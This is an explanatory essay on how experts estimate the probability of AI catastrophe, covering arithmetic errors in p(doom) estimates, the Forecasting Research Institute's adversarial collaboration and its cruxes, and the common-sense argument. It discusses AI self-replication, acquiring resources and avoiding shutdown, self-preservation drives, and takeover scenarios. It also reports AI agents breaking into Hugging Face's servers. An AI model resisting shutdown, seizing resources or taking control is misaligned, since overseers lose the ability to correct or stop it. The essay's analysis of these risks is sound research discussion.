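The multiplication makes the risk look a fifth of what her own beliefs imply. It is wrong because the first story's failure is evidence that the pessimist is right. Once that story has failed, the chance that the second also fails is 82% rather than 50%. The chances for the third and fourth, given that all the earlier ones failed, are about 89% and 90%. Multiplying 0.5 × 0.82 × 0.89 × 0.90 gives the correct risk of 33%.

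Her case is extreme, but milder ones are probably common. If companies are racing too hard to agree on a ban, they may well be racing too hard to do careful work on alignment and oversight. Cappelen and colleagues avoid the error in principle, since each of their percentages is conditional on the earlier stories having failed. They also say that the difficulties for benign goals and for oversight overlap. But a reader who fills in the numbers can still make the error by not really imagining the earlier failures. One sign of this is that the reader would have given a late step the same figure if it had come first.

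A second mistake is to list too many steps. Ten steps at 90% each multiply to 35%, and twenty multiply to 12%. That is correct if each step has a 10% chance of failing, but people are often reluctant to write 99%, so every extra step is another chance to give too low a number. Dividing a step in two shouldn't change the overall probability. If Carlsmith's step 4 has a 65% chance, two equal halves must have about 81% each. Someone who gives both halves 65% cuts the estimate by about a third with no new evidence.

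A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, a forum post about Carlsmith's report, noted that a 5% estimate means being about 95% confident that there will be no such disaster by 2070, which seemed to the commenter "an awful lot of confidence".

Long lists of steps can also exaggerate the risk. If survival required all four things to go right, rather than any one of them, and each had a 50% chance, the chance of survival would be about 6% and the chance of doom 94%. So it helps to ask which outcome has more requirements before arguing about the percentages.

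Some estimates leave out routes to catastrophe. The passenger in the earlier example might also miss her connection by going to the wrong gate, so her total risk is more than 15%. Carlsmith said he would probably add a percentage point or two for power-seeking that doesn't fit his premises, but that would still exclude a terrorist using AI to design a virus. *The Economics of p(doom)* has two routes. In one, AI arrives, takes over and is misaligned. In the other, it arrives and takes over with good aims, but nobody can correct it when those aims later go wrong. If every step has a probability of 50%, the first route has a 12.5% chance and the second 6.25%. The two can't both happen, so the total is about 19%.

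Real estimates can have a similar gap. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* reports a 22% chance of an AI takeover, of which 15 percentage points come from systems that humans build. Someone who asked only about those systems would miss nearly a third of the takeover risk.

It is just as easy to leave out routes to survival. One check is to list every outcome with its share. For the moderate optimist, technical barriers save humanity in 50% of cases, a ban in 25%, benign goals in 12.5% and oversight in 6.25%, which leaves 6.25% for destruction. These add up to 100%, so any future that fits none of the five has been left out. Cappelen and colleagues mention a few unusual futures, including a stable conflict between rival AI systems and people merging with machines. They treat these as special cases of their four stories but allow for a fifth category. If that fifth category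 had a 20% chance of saving us after the other four had failed, the chance of destruction would fall from 6.25% to 5%.

### The estimate of 2.76%

Robins (2025), in *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*, shows how much the final arithmetic can matter. The blogger Liam Robins took a list of eleven claims from Liron Shapira, who hosts a debate show about AI doom. Anyone who doesn't expect doom should accept at least one of them. Robins gave these probabilities:

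| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| AGI won't arrive by 2040 | 15% |
| AI can't go far beyond human intelligence | 1% |
| AI won't be a physical threat | 1% |
| Intelligence brings moral goodness | 30% |
| AI won't try to conquer the universe | 50% |
| People can align superintelligence | 20% |
| People will stop a misaligned system in time | 20% |
| A misaligned superintelligence will spare us | 1% |
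| If people solve alignment, things go well | 80% |

He combined them in a flowchart and got 30.63%. The numbers produce this total, give or take rounding, if there are two routes to doom. In the first, every claim except the last is false, which has a probability of

0.85 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.70 × 0.50 × 0.80 × 0.80 × 0.99 ≈ 18.5%.

In the second, superintelligence arrives and no misaligned system tries to take over (61%), but the future still turns out badly (20% of those cases), perhaps because a dictator controls the AI. That adds 12.2 percentage points, about two fifths of his total probability of doom, which a list confined to AI takeovers would miss.

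Robins then multiplied the 30.63% by three "Bayes factors" (likelihood ratios). He used 0.75 because past predictions of doom had failed, 0.2 because superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) thought the risk was tiny, and 0.6 because AI developers and officials did not seem worried. The product of the three factors is 0.09, which lowers the estimate to 2.76% (0.3063 × 0.09).

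But a likelihood ratio multiplies the odds, not the probability. A probability of 30.63% is odds of 0.442, and multiplying by 0.09 gives odds of 0.040, or a probability of 3.8%. The error is modest here but grows with the starting probability. One commenter noticed that Robins's method could never give an answer above 9%, whatever probability the steps produced. Someone who started at 99% would drop to 9%, while the correct calculation gives 90%.

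The choice of factors is a bigger problem than the arithmetic. The superforecasters presumably already knew about the failed predictions, so the first two factors partly count the same evidence twice. Another commenter pointed out that the superforecasters' average of 0.12% also came from a study that deliberately sought out forecasters skeptical about AI risk. A government official wrote in that Robins greatly overestimated what top officials know.

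Shapira's *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End* links to a version of Robins's post from eleven days later, with 3.38% in the title. By August 2026 Robins had raised his estimate to 17.42%. In *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (2026), he calls his earlier use of Bayes factors "completely wrong". He had also become surer that AGI would arrive by 2040 and more doubtful that intelligence brings goodness, though slightly more hopeful that people would stop a misaligned system. These changes raised the steps' combined probability from 37.5% to 42.2%. His old Bayes factors would have reduced 42.2% to 3.8%, so hardly any of the rise from 3.38% to 17.42% comes from the steps.

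Nearly all of it comes from how he now allows for other people's opinions. He gives a 60% weight to the superforecasters' latest median, 0.88%, and 40% to his own estimate, 42.2%. He admits that this is largely arbitrary and that he could have averaged on a logarithmic scale instead. Averaging the logarithms of the odds with the same weights would give 4.9%. The superforecasters were also answering a different question, about AI killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2050, whereas his figure includes bad futures in which most people survive.

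### The case that everyone dies

At the other extreme is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The title is a conditional claim about superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than any human. *Are you just pessimistic?*, on the book's companion website, summarizes the argument. Researchers are trying to build such AI and will probably succeed at some point, but current methods give people very little say over what future it would steer towards. Most of the many directions it could take aren't good for us.

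Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with a prediction that in two hundred years there will be exactly eight whales, all of them purple. Anyone can invent hundreds of stories that end that way and hundreds that don't, but it would be silly to conclude that the chance is about 50%. The outcome is so specific that it won't happen unless something powerful is aiming for it. They think a good future with superintelligence is specific in the same way, so each hopeful story is one narrow path among many. This is a fair warning against giving every survival story a 50% chance because there are arguments on both sides.

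Having many bad directions doesn't by itself make a bad outcome likely. Most ways of bolting aircraft parts together would produce something that can't fly, but most aircraft fly, because engineers don't choose at random. AI companies are also aiming for a good outcome, so the argument depends mostly on the claim that their methods give them very little control over what they get.

Robins's steps help show where he and the book differ. The book's claim assumes that somebody builds superintelligence, so the comparison should too. That assumption raises the total for his June 2025 steps to 36%. The rows below change his steps, one after another, to match a simplified version of the book's view. The website gives no probabilities for these steps, so the certainties in the rows are only approximate.

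| Change, added to those above it | Chance of doom |
|---|---|
| None | 36% |
| Intelligence does not bring moral goodness | 43% |
| The AI tries to take over | 67% |
| Attempts to align it fail | 79% |
| Nobody stops it in time | 98% |

The first three changes all concern the AI's goals, and together they account for most of the increase, though changing the steps in another order would divide it differently. Robins hardly disagrees with the book about what a superintelligence could do. He gives only a 1% chance that AI poses no physical threat, and a 1% chance that a misaligned superintelligence would spare us.

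He thinks AI might have bad aims but little ambition, a possibility the book's argument largely excludes. His examples of limited ambition are monks who live in caves, and Ming China, which had the fleet to conquer much of the Indian Ocean coast in the fifteenth century but stopped its voyages. He puts the probability of this at only 8%, because even an AI that wanted to be left alone would have reasons to get rid of people who might disturb it.

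On one step, the book is more optimistic than Robins. It expresses little fear of a bleak or dystopian future as long as AI doesn't end humanity's future altogether, while Robins gives a 20% chance that things go badly even after people solve alignment. His estimate fell from 31% to 2.76% because he applied a discount for past predictions and other people's opinions, not because of any disagreement about AI itself. He has since withdrawn most of that discount.

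## Finding where optimists and pessimists part

Robins's steps and the book by Yudkowsky and Soares differ mostly on an AI's goals, but comparing them doesn't show what either side would have to learn to change its mind. Finding that out requires identifying a crux, a question whose answer would substantially change a person's estimate of the probability of catastrophe.

Suppose one friend thinks a restaurant has a 60% chance of closing within a year, and another thinks the chance is 10%. They discover that both would say 80% if the landlord doubles the rent and 5% if he doesn't. They differ because the first friend thinks the chance of a doubling is 73% and the second thinks it is 7%. The rent is an ideal crux, because they will agree as soon as they know what the landlord has decided.

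Most disagreements are more complicated. The friends might both expect the rent to double but disagree about whether the restaurant could afford it. Learning the new rent would then do little to narrow their disagreement, and might even widen it.

### The arithmetic of a crux

To test a possible crux, each person needs to give three numbers: the chance that the answer is yes, and their probability of doom after a yes and after a no. These have to fit with the probability they hold now:

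P(doom) = P(yes) × P(doom | yes) + P(no) × P(doom | no)

A skeptic might put the chance of human extinction from AI at 1% and say that a certain laboratory result, which she gives a 20% chance, would raise it to 4%. Her probability without the result, x, must satisfy 0.2 × 4% + 0.8 × x = 1%, so x is 0.25%. If the result doesn't appear, she must cut her estimate to a quarter of what it was. People easily forget that if a result would raise their estimate, consistency requires them to lower it when the result doesn't appear, though only very slightly if the result was very unlikely.

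The same arithmetic limits how much a confident person can expect to change her estimate. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% cannot give more than a 10% chance to seeing evidence that would raise her estimate to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. Someone with a very low estimate is therefore also predicting that alarming evidence probably won't turn up.

A good crux needs an answer that is both uncertain and important. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, combine the two in a single score. If a person's probability moves from p to q, they measure the size of the move as

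D = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

and average D over the two answers, weighted by how likely the person thinks each one is. They then compare this with the score for learning for certain whether the catastrophe happens. The skeptic's laboratory result scores about 15% of that maximum. A more shocking result that would take her from 1% to 20%, but has only a 1-in-200 chance, scores about 4%, because its likely absence would lower her estimate only to 0.9%.

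### Eight weeks of arguing

Rosenberg and colleagues, most of whom work at the Forecasting Research Institute, looked for cruxes like these in April and May 2023. They used an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together on the question that divides them. Eleven "skeptics", nine superforecasters and two experts, had given AI less than a 1% chance of causing human extinction by 2100. Eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. The team began its search for the concerned participants with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

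The participants argued on an online forum and in about 35 moderated video calls, where each was asked to summarize the other's view before looking for cruxes. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

They forecast the chance of an "existential catastrophe" caused by AI by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse that kept either the population below 1 million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. Disempowerment alone didn't count, so the figures are not directly comparable with Carlsmith's.

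After eight weeks the concerned group's median had fallen from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%. The arguments explain only part of this small convergence, because three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts gave the reaction of governments and the public to AI as the reason. GPT-4 had just come out, and politicians were starting to take notice.

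Each group could summarize the other's best arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the remaining gap. Skeptics thought killing everybody is hard and many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, whereas concerned participants thought many things would have to go right for it to survive.

The lack of a winner does not make the project a failure. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026) surveyed and interviewed 29 scholars from 13 such projects in various fields and found that the projects usually led to a deeper understanding of the problem rather than a clear winner. The sample includes only people who finished a collaboration, so it probably makes the method look better than it is.

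Both groups thought AI would very likely outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100. The median skeptic gave this a 90% chance and the median concerned participant 88%. But they disagreed about what would follow. The concerned group's median forecast for when AI would displace humans as the main force deciding the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450.

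Much of the gap disappeared when the forecasts covered a longer period and a wider range of bad outcomes. The concerned group gave a 40% chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human life miserable within a thousand years, and the skeptics gave 30%. The skeptics were much less worried about this century than about the centuries after it.

### What would change their minds

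The participants and organizers came up with about 250 possible cruxes and made forecasts on the most promising. The table gives the median forecasts for some of these cruxes. "Risk" is the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. Each median was taken separately, so the numbers in a row needn't satisfy the formula above.

| What might happen by 2030 | Concerned: chance | Concerned: risk if yes / if no | Skeptics: chance | Skeptics: risk if yes / if no |
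|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their own estimates | 20% | 6% / 32.4% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| Experts chosen by the concerned group accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% / 23.8% | 5% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 30% | 28% / 16.7% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
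| Major powers are formally at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% / 18.9% | 2% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| AI solves one of a list of famous open problems in mathematics | 10% | 20% / 23.8% | 20% | 0.12% / 0.1% |
| AI forecasts better than a team of superforecasters | 33% | 26% / 21% | 19% | 0.2% / 0.1% |

Among the questions due to be settled by 2030, the most informative one for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. A superforecaster who learns in 2030 that other superforecasters have become worried can reasonably infer that they have seen something worrying. But the median skeptic's view would not shift at all if alignment researchers changed their minds.

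Rosenberg and colleagues therefore expect the question about alignment researchers to widen the gap. The answer is most likely no, which would make the concerned group more worried and leave the skeptics' views unchanged.

The table also shows that the two groups count different things as evidence. A theoretical solution to alignment would almost end the concerned group's worry, while the skeptics would ignore it. Skeptics were more interested in demonstrations, such as an AI that had interfered in an election on its own initiative. They tended to reason from how slowly the world usually changes, while the concerned group thought more about the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived.

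Whether the US economy would grow by at least 4% a year until 2030 had no effect on either group's median forecast. Longer-term growth mattered much more to the concerned participants. The most informative question for them was whether, in some year up to 2070, world output would exceed its previous record by more than 15%. They gave this a 43% chance, while the skeptics gave it 2%.

The question most likely to narrow the gap was the first in the table, about replication and shutdown. It was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one skeptic and one concerned participant. One typical pair, under the pseudonyms Blake and Yael, shows how it would work:

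| | Blake (skeptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk now | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Chance of yes | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk if yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Risk if no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

A yes would push them further apart. They should expect to end up closer only because a no is more likely and would make Yael less worried. If the chance of a yes is 22%, a compromise between their two figures, the expected gap is 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.6 points. So the best crux from eight weeks of work would narrow their gap of nearly 23 points by about one point on average. On the study's own logarithmic measure, it removes about 5% of the disagreement.

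That is disappointing, but 2030 was only seven years away, compared with seventy-seven for 2100. If one near-term question could settle most of the disagreement, the two groups would probably have found it already.

### Replication and shutdown since 2023

The answer to the replication question depends on the findings of METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar project. The answer is yes only if evaluators conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can make workable plans to copy themselves, acquire the resources they need, and avoid being switched off outside a controlled environment. This must be shown in real conditions or in a close simulation.

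AI agents hacked Hugging Face's servers, which is relevant because breaking into other people's computers is one way for an AI system to acquire resources. The break-in doesn't settle the question, because it doesn't show that the agents could also copy themselves and survive a determined attempt to shut them down. On its own, it should move people somewhat towards expecting a yes, and it should move the median skeptic, who gave a yes only a 1% chance, more than the median concerned participant, who gave it 25%.

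The wording is also open to interpretation. Avoiding being switched off could mean paying several cloud companies to run copies of the system, so that another starts whenever one stops, or it could mean breaking into guarded data centres and hiding there, which is far harder. One skeptic said in 2023 that models might have the three abilities only in a weak form, and that a yes would probably lead people to work harder on safeguards. If evaluators announce a yes based on the easier version, such a skeptic could accept the finding and keep their estimate at 0.1%.

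Two of the other cruxes have moved faster. AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, which suggests that the answer to the mathematics question is yes. Under the study's rules, a panel of experts must make the final decision by judging whether AI supplied the key parts of the solution. Both groups had thought this outcome unlikely, but neither had expected it to matter much for the risk.

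AI forecasters are also close to meeting the last condition in the table. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters still outscored a team of the ten best bots, but by a margin that could easily be due to chance. Every crux depends on conditional forecasts, which are harder, and Alexander puts them first among the things AI forecasters still have to prove they can do.

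It isn't clear that people can reliably predict how new information would change their forecasts. When the concerned participants spent about ten minutes on a question about two AI-caused disasters of increasing size, their median estimate of the risk if the answer was yes was 37%. It was 17% when they spent about an hour. They also said that new AI policies would hardly affect their forecasts, but several later became less worried because politicians were taking an interest. With only eleven people in each group, chance could easily have changed the order of many of the cruxes. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025) has since reported the main findings in a peer-reviewed journal.

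### Arguments on a podcast

Adversarial collaborations are slow, and they need opponents willing to talk to each other. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) instead studied what guests had already said on Lex Fridman's podcast, a long-running interview series that often covers AI. They used several language models to extract 1,943 conclusions and break the argument for each into its premises, typically about five.

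They sorted the premises into five types: current facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values. For example, LeCun doubts that today's systems understand the physical world, but he also forecasts that everyone will have an AI assistant at least as clever as any AI that tries to manipulate them. His causal premise is that the assistant will block such attacks as a spam filter blocks junk mail. Yampolskiy's causal premise is that guaranteeing safety would mean keeping the most complex software ever written free of bugs for a century or more.

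Koçak and colleagues then compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments to find pairs of claims that could not both be true. For existential risk, the conflicts were mainly between forecasts and causal premises. The two sides rarely disagreed about current facts, although premises about current facts were the most common type on the podcast as a whole. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, agree on the present state of the technology and agree that human extinction would be unacceptable, but they disagree about how quickly AI will improve and whether people could recover from its failures.

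Values and definitions mattered more in the debate about AI companions. Two guests might agree that a chatbot makes lonely people feel better but disagree about whether this counts as human connection. The debate about existential risk was also the most direct. Opposing conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of its pairs, compared with 37% for jobs and 26% for relationships.

This is encouraging because evidence can in principle change a belief about causes, whereas it may not help people who want different things. But the evidence might arrive too late. If LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree about whether people could recover from a serious failure of very capable AI, the most direct test would be an actual failure of that kind.

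The method is limited because podcast guests are not a representative sample, and the reasons they give in an interview may not be why they hold their views. About three quarters of the conclusions relied on at least one premise that the guest never stated and the language models had to infer. Values were the premises most often left unstated, in 43% of cases, so the finding that values matter little depends partly on how well the models inferred them. Human coders checked the arguments of thirty speakers.

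The common-sense argument relies on the premise that understanding what people mean will cause a system to act accordingly. Optimists and pessimists could agree about everything a present-day model understands and still disagree about that premise.

### Tools and agents

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with experience in AI, who rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Their answers tended to form two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool thought that future systems would have no goals of their own, that humans could always switch them off, and that talk of catastrophe was overstated. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves.

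| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

The professions hardly differed on whether AI would develop a drive to preserve itself, but they differed much more on whether people could switch it off anyway. If that pattern is real, showing that AI can prevent people from switching it off would do more to bring the professions together than showing that it has the drive.

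The pattern may not be real, though. Only about 10% of the 1,090 people contacted took part, and the safety researchers' averages are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered. Most came from a single AI safety fellowship. The clusters are also loose, because Field links two beliefs when their correlation is as low as 0.25, where one belief accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other.

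Many people didn't fit neatly into either camp. Of those surveyed, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. These views are consistent, since even a small risk of catastrophe can be worth worrying about. One skeptic in the adversarial collaboration said that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

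The least worried respondents were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety. Of all respondents, 63% had either never heard of instrumental convergence, which two of Carlsmith's steps rely on, or had only heard of it. Field suggests that explaining such concepts better would help. That might make the debate easier to understand, but there is little reason to think it would end the disagreement. People who are already worried are more likely to read about AI safety, which could produce the same correlation. And the skeptics studied by Rosenberg and colleagues barely changed their minds after spending 80 hours on the subject, even though they could explain the case for concern.

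### Who has been right about AI so far

Past accuracy might settle the disagreement if argument doesn't. The skeptics had all taken part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its participants forecast long-term dangers and nearer events that have since happened. The median AI expert gave AI a 3% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave it 0.38%.

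Both groups expected AI to improve much more slowly than it did. The superforecasters' median forecast for the first AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, was 2035, and the experts said 2030. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think reached the gold-medal standard in 2025, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026).

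You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports a similar result from a follow-up in September 2025. Superforecasters had given only a 9.7% probability to the scores that AI went on to achieve on certain benchmarks. This is a second-hand summary, so the exact figure may be inaccurate, but it fits the Olympiad result. Several such misses are also weaker evidence than they look, because anyone who underestimates the speed of AI progress in general will be wrong about many benchmarks at once.

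More recent forecasts have also mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

The largest forecasting errors were in mathematics. In its December 2024 survey, AI Impacts asked more than a thousand AI researchers when AI would solve an open problem like those of the Millennium Prize. Their median answer was about 2054, and AI did it in 2026. Todd, who was more bullish than most, gave a 7% chance of this by the end of 2027. He also expected AI to reach 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September.

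Some forecasts of AI progress have been accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, close to the actual 40.7%. Forecasts for two other benchmarks were fairly close, though on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, AI did 20 percentage points better than expected. Forecasting one year ahead seems much easier than forecasting three or more.

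Some people who worry publicly about extinction have also predicted too much, too soon. AI Forecast Ledger grades public predictions. It had settled five by August 2026 and judged four of them wrong. Those four included Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete, Amodei's that it would write 90% of code by 2025, and Musk's that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site picks the most prominent predictions, which are probably not the most careful. Todd found that what company leaders predicted usually happened, but late. Developments they expected within six months tended to take six to eighteen.

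Most forecasters were also right that AI would not yet have a large effect on economic growth or employment, which supports the skeptics. The skeptics had underestimated what AI would be able to do, but their general view that the world changes slowly has been more accurate so far.

### From AI progress to catastrophe

So experts deserve more weight than superforecasters on how fast AI will improve. The evidence that they also deserve more weight on whether AI will cause a catastrophe is much weaker.

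In the adversarial collaboration, nearly all the disagreement is about what happens after AI outperforms people at nearly all mental work, which no benchmark score tests directly. The median skeptic gave such AI a 90% chance of arriving by 2100 and a catastrophe a 0.12% chance. The concerned group's figures were 88% and 20%. If a catastrophe requires such AI, the chance of catastrophe once it arrives is 0.13% by the skeptics' estimates and about 23% by the concerned group's. Even if the skeptics became certain that such AI was coming, their overall estimate of catastrophe would rise only from 0.12% to 0.13%.

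Faster progress leaves more years before 2100 in which something could go wrong. One skeptic said his view would be substantially different if the question covered later centuries, because powerful AI would take time to arrive, become misaligned and kill everybody. Anyone who relied on that argument should be more worried now, because forecasters badly underestimated the pace of progress. Skeptics who mainly argue that killing everyone is hard, or that governments would react in time, have less reason to change their view.

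A good record on ordinary questions doesn't solve the problem either. In one large forecasting project that helped establish superforecasters' reputation, the average question was open for 214 days, so forecasters could learn from their mistakes. Nobody has had such practice forecasting human extinction, and Rosenberg and colleagues say there is no evidence that anyone can forecast technological change well over such long periods.

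Experts have a different weakness. People who think AI is likely to kill everyone are more likely to make a career of studying the danger. The experts may still be right, but their average estimate is weaker evidence than an average from people who chose the subject for other reasons. Neither group's record justifies ignoring the other.

### Combining 20% and 0.12%

Suppose a reader decides to give the two groups equal weight. The obvious method is to average their final medians:

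(20% + 0.12%) / 2 ≈ 10%

Another is to take the geometric mean of the odds, which means multiplying the two odds together and taking the square root. A probability of 20% is odds of 0.25, and 0.12% is odds of about 0.0012:

√(0.25 × 0.0012) ≈ 0.0173

This is a probability of about 1.7%. Giving the same two opinions equal weight has led to answers that differ by a factor of six. Robins faced this choice when he combined his own estimate with the superforecasters'.

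The simple average suits someone who thinks that one group's reasoning is basically right but can't tell which. A 50% chance that the risk is 20% and a 50% chance that it is 0.12% average out to a risk of about 10%. The geometric mean suits someone who thinks that both groups are partly right and that each could be wrong by some multiple in either direction. It gives odds about 14 times lower than the concerned group's and 14 times higher than the skeptics'.

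The simple average almost ignores how confident the skeptics are. If they had all said 0.0001%, as one of them did, the average would still be 10%, but the geometric mean would fall to 0.05%. Because one person can bring the geometric mean close to zero by typing a few extra zeros, it works badly when people haven't thought about whether they mean one in a thousand or one in a million.

The methods also respond differently to new evidence. Suppose researchers find something ten times as likely to appear if AI is going to cause an existential catastrophe as if it isn't. The concerned group should raise its estimate from 20% to 71%, and the skeptics should raise theirs from 0.12% to 1.2%. The average of these new estimates is 36%, but updating the original 10% average on the same evidence gives 53%. Someone who initially gave each group an even chance of being correct should arrive at 53%,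 because the evidence also makes the concerned group more likely to be correct. Averaging the new estimates with equal weights ignores this. The geometric mean gives about 15% whether the estimates are combined before or after the update.

The organizers picked both groups for their strong disagreement, so neither 10% nor 1.7% is an estimate of what experts in general believe. But the choice between the two figures can determine whether a policy is worth adopting. The safety rule described earlier, which would halve the risk of extinction at a small cost, was worth adopting if that risk was above 2%. If almost all of the forecast risk is of extinction, a government that averages the probabilities should adopt the rule, and one that uses the geometric mean should narrowly reject it.

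## Stating the argument that common sense makes AI safer

The skeptics in the adversarial collaboration mostly argued that killing everybody is hard and that the world changes slowly. Supporters of the common-sense argument have a different reason for a low estimate. They think a machine clever enough to overpower humanity would also be too sensible to do it, at least by accident.

### Marcus, Pinker and Loosemore

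In a video for the website Big Think, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus criticized Bostrom's paperclip story. In Marcus's retelling, the machine runs out of metal and starts taking it from people, whose bodies contain a little. Marcus objected that a machine able to chase people down for their metal would already have "a lot of common sense, a lot of understanding of the world". If it also had a basic law against harming humans, like the one Isaac Asimov imagined for robots in the 1940s, he argued, it would leave them alone. He did not expect people to build machines that resourceful before they had built in both the common sense and the values.

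The psychologist Steven Pinker made a similar case in his book *Enlightenment Now* (2018). He found it implausible that an AI could be brilliant enough to rewire human brains but still cause havoc through a simple misunderstanding. He saw working out what a speaker means as part of intelligence, so engineers could hardly build an intelligent machine without that ability. He also doubted that people clever enough to build such a machine would put it in charge of the world without testing it. This last point relies on the engineers' caution rather than the machine's common sense, so it belongs with the survival story that Cappelen and colleagues call oversight.

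Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher, made a more careful argument. He described a machine told to make humans happy that puts everybody on a dopamine drip while they beg it not to. Such a machine would have failed to understand that people normally get some say in their own happiness, yet it would have to see through every attempt to shut it down. Loosemore thought pessimists had to show that a mind could be so foolish in one area and so brilliant in all the others. He explicitly rejected the cruder argument that a machine too dumb to understand an order to be friendly is too dumb to be dangerous.

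Marcus still dismisses the paperclip story, but he now gives other reasons for thinking extinction unlikely. In an interview published by CGTN as *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023), he said that extinction did not worry him much "at least for now" and that he was more concerned about poor control over AI systems. In *LLMs*, Marcus (2025) called language models dishonest and unpredictable, and asked whether we would ever be able to control them.

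The following month, in *Why my p(doom) has risen, dramatically*, Marcus raised his probability of human extinction from "vanishingly unlikely" to about 3%. He still thought the paperclip example was contrived, but he had become more worried about Elon Musk, whose company could not stop its chatbot, Grok, from producing antisemitic abuse. Marcus imagined somebody powerful and reckless giving enormous power to an AI that was "not necessarily very smart". His argument in the video doesn't rule this out, because it covers only smart machines.

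*No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, September 2026) tells readers not to worry about extinction by 2030. Marcus does not believe that machines are trying to take over or soon will be, and he has never seen a convincing account of how even a superintelligent machine with that motive would kill every human. He may be less optimistic about the distant future, since the podcast The Good Fight introduces him as believing that superior AI may eventually pose a serious threat to humanity. We can therefore learn little from his 3% about how strong the common-sense argument is.

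### Three premises

Without its examples, the argument has three premises:

1. An AI system could cause a catastrophe only if it understood the physical world well.
2. A system that understood the physical world that well would also understand what people want.
3. A system that understood what people want would act on it.

If all three are true, a system capable of causing a catastrophe would act on what people want and so would not cause one. A catastrophe here means human extinction or a permanent loss of human control.

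The logic works, except that "what people want" doesn't specify which people. A machine that did exactly what its user wanted would help a terrorist who wanted to cause a plague. The argument therefore applies only to catastrophes that nobody intends, and Marcus says that bad actors have always been his main fear.

The phrase "common sense" makes it easy to confuse three things that the premises involve: knowing how objects behave, knowing what people want, and being motivated by what they want. A cat that pushes a cup off a table expects it to fall but, as far as anyone can tell, has no idea that its owner is fond of the cup. A burglar can guess which necklace a family would most hate to lose, and he takes it anyway. A friend who moves the cup back from the edge knows how cups behave and what the owner wants, and she is also motivated by what the owner wants.

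Premise 1 requires only the kind of knowledge the cat has. Premise 2 moves from the cat to the burglar, and premise 3 moves from the burglar to the friend.

Premise 1 is doubtful, because a system might do terrible damage by breaking into computers or manipulating people without knowing much about cups. The missing-understanding argument, that AI is not dangerous yet because it lacks intuitive physics, relies on the same premise. Even if premise 1 is true, it is reassuring by itself only until machines acquire that understanding. After that, any reassurance depends on the other two premises, and if either is false, teaching machines intuitive physics could make them more dangerous.

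As the cat shows, a mind can understand objects without understanding people. Loosemore's example suggests a better reason to believe that a dangerous machine would understand us, which is that it could not defeat people without predicting what they would do. This reason has little to do with physics, and it is not enough to establish premise 2, because a poker player can often tell when an opponent will fold without knowing what he wants out of life. But it is a good reason to expect that a machine able to outwit all of humanity would know a great deal about human wishes, and the leading pessimists agree that it would.

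Someone who accepts premises 1 and 2 but rejects premise 3 can still conclude that a system capable of catastrophe would not cause one by misunderstanding us. That conclusion would reassure anyone who mainly fears a misunderstanding, but it would do little to change Carlsmith's estimate, because none of his six steps requires a system to misunderstand anybody.

### The paperclip example

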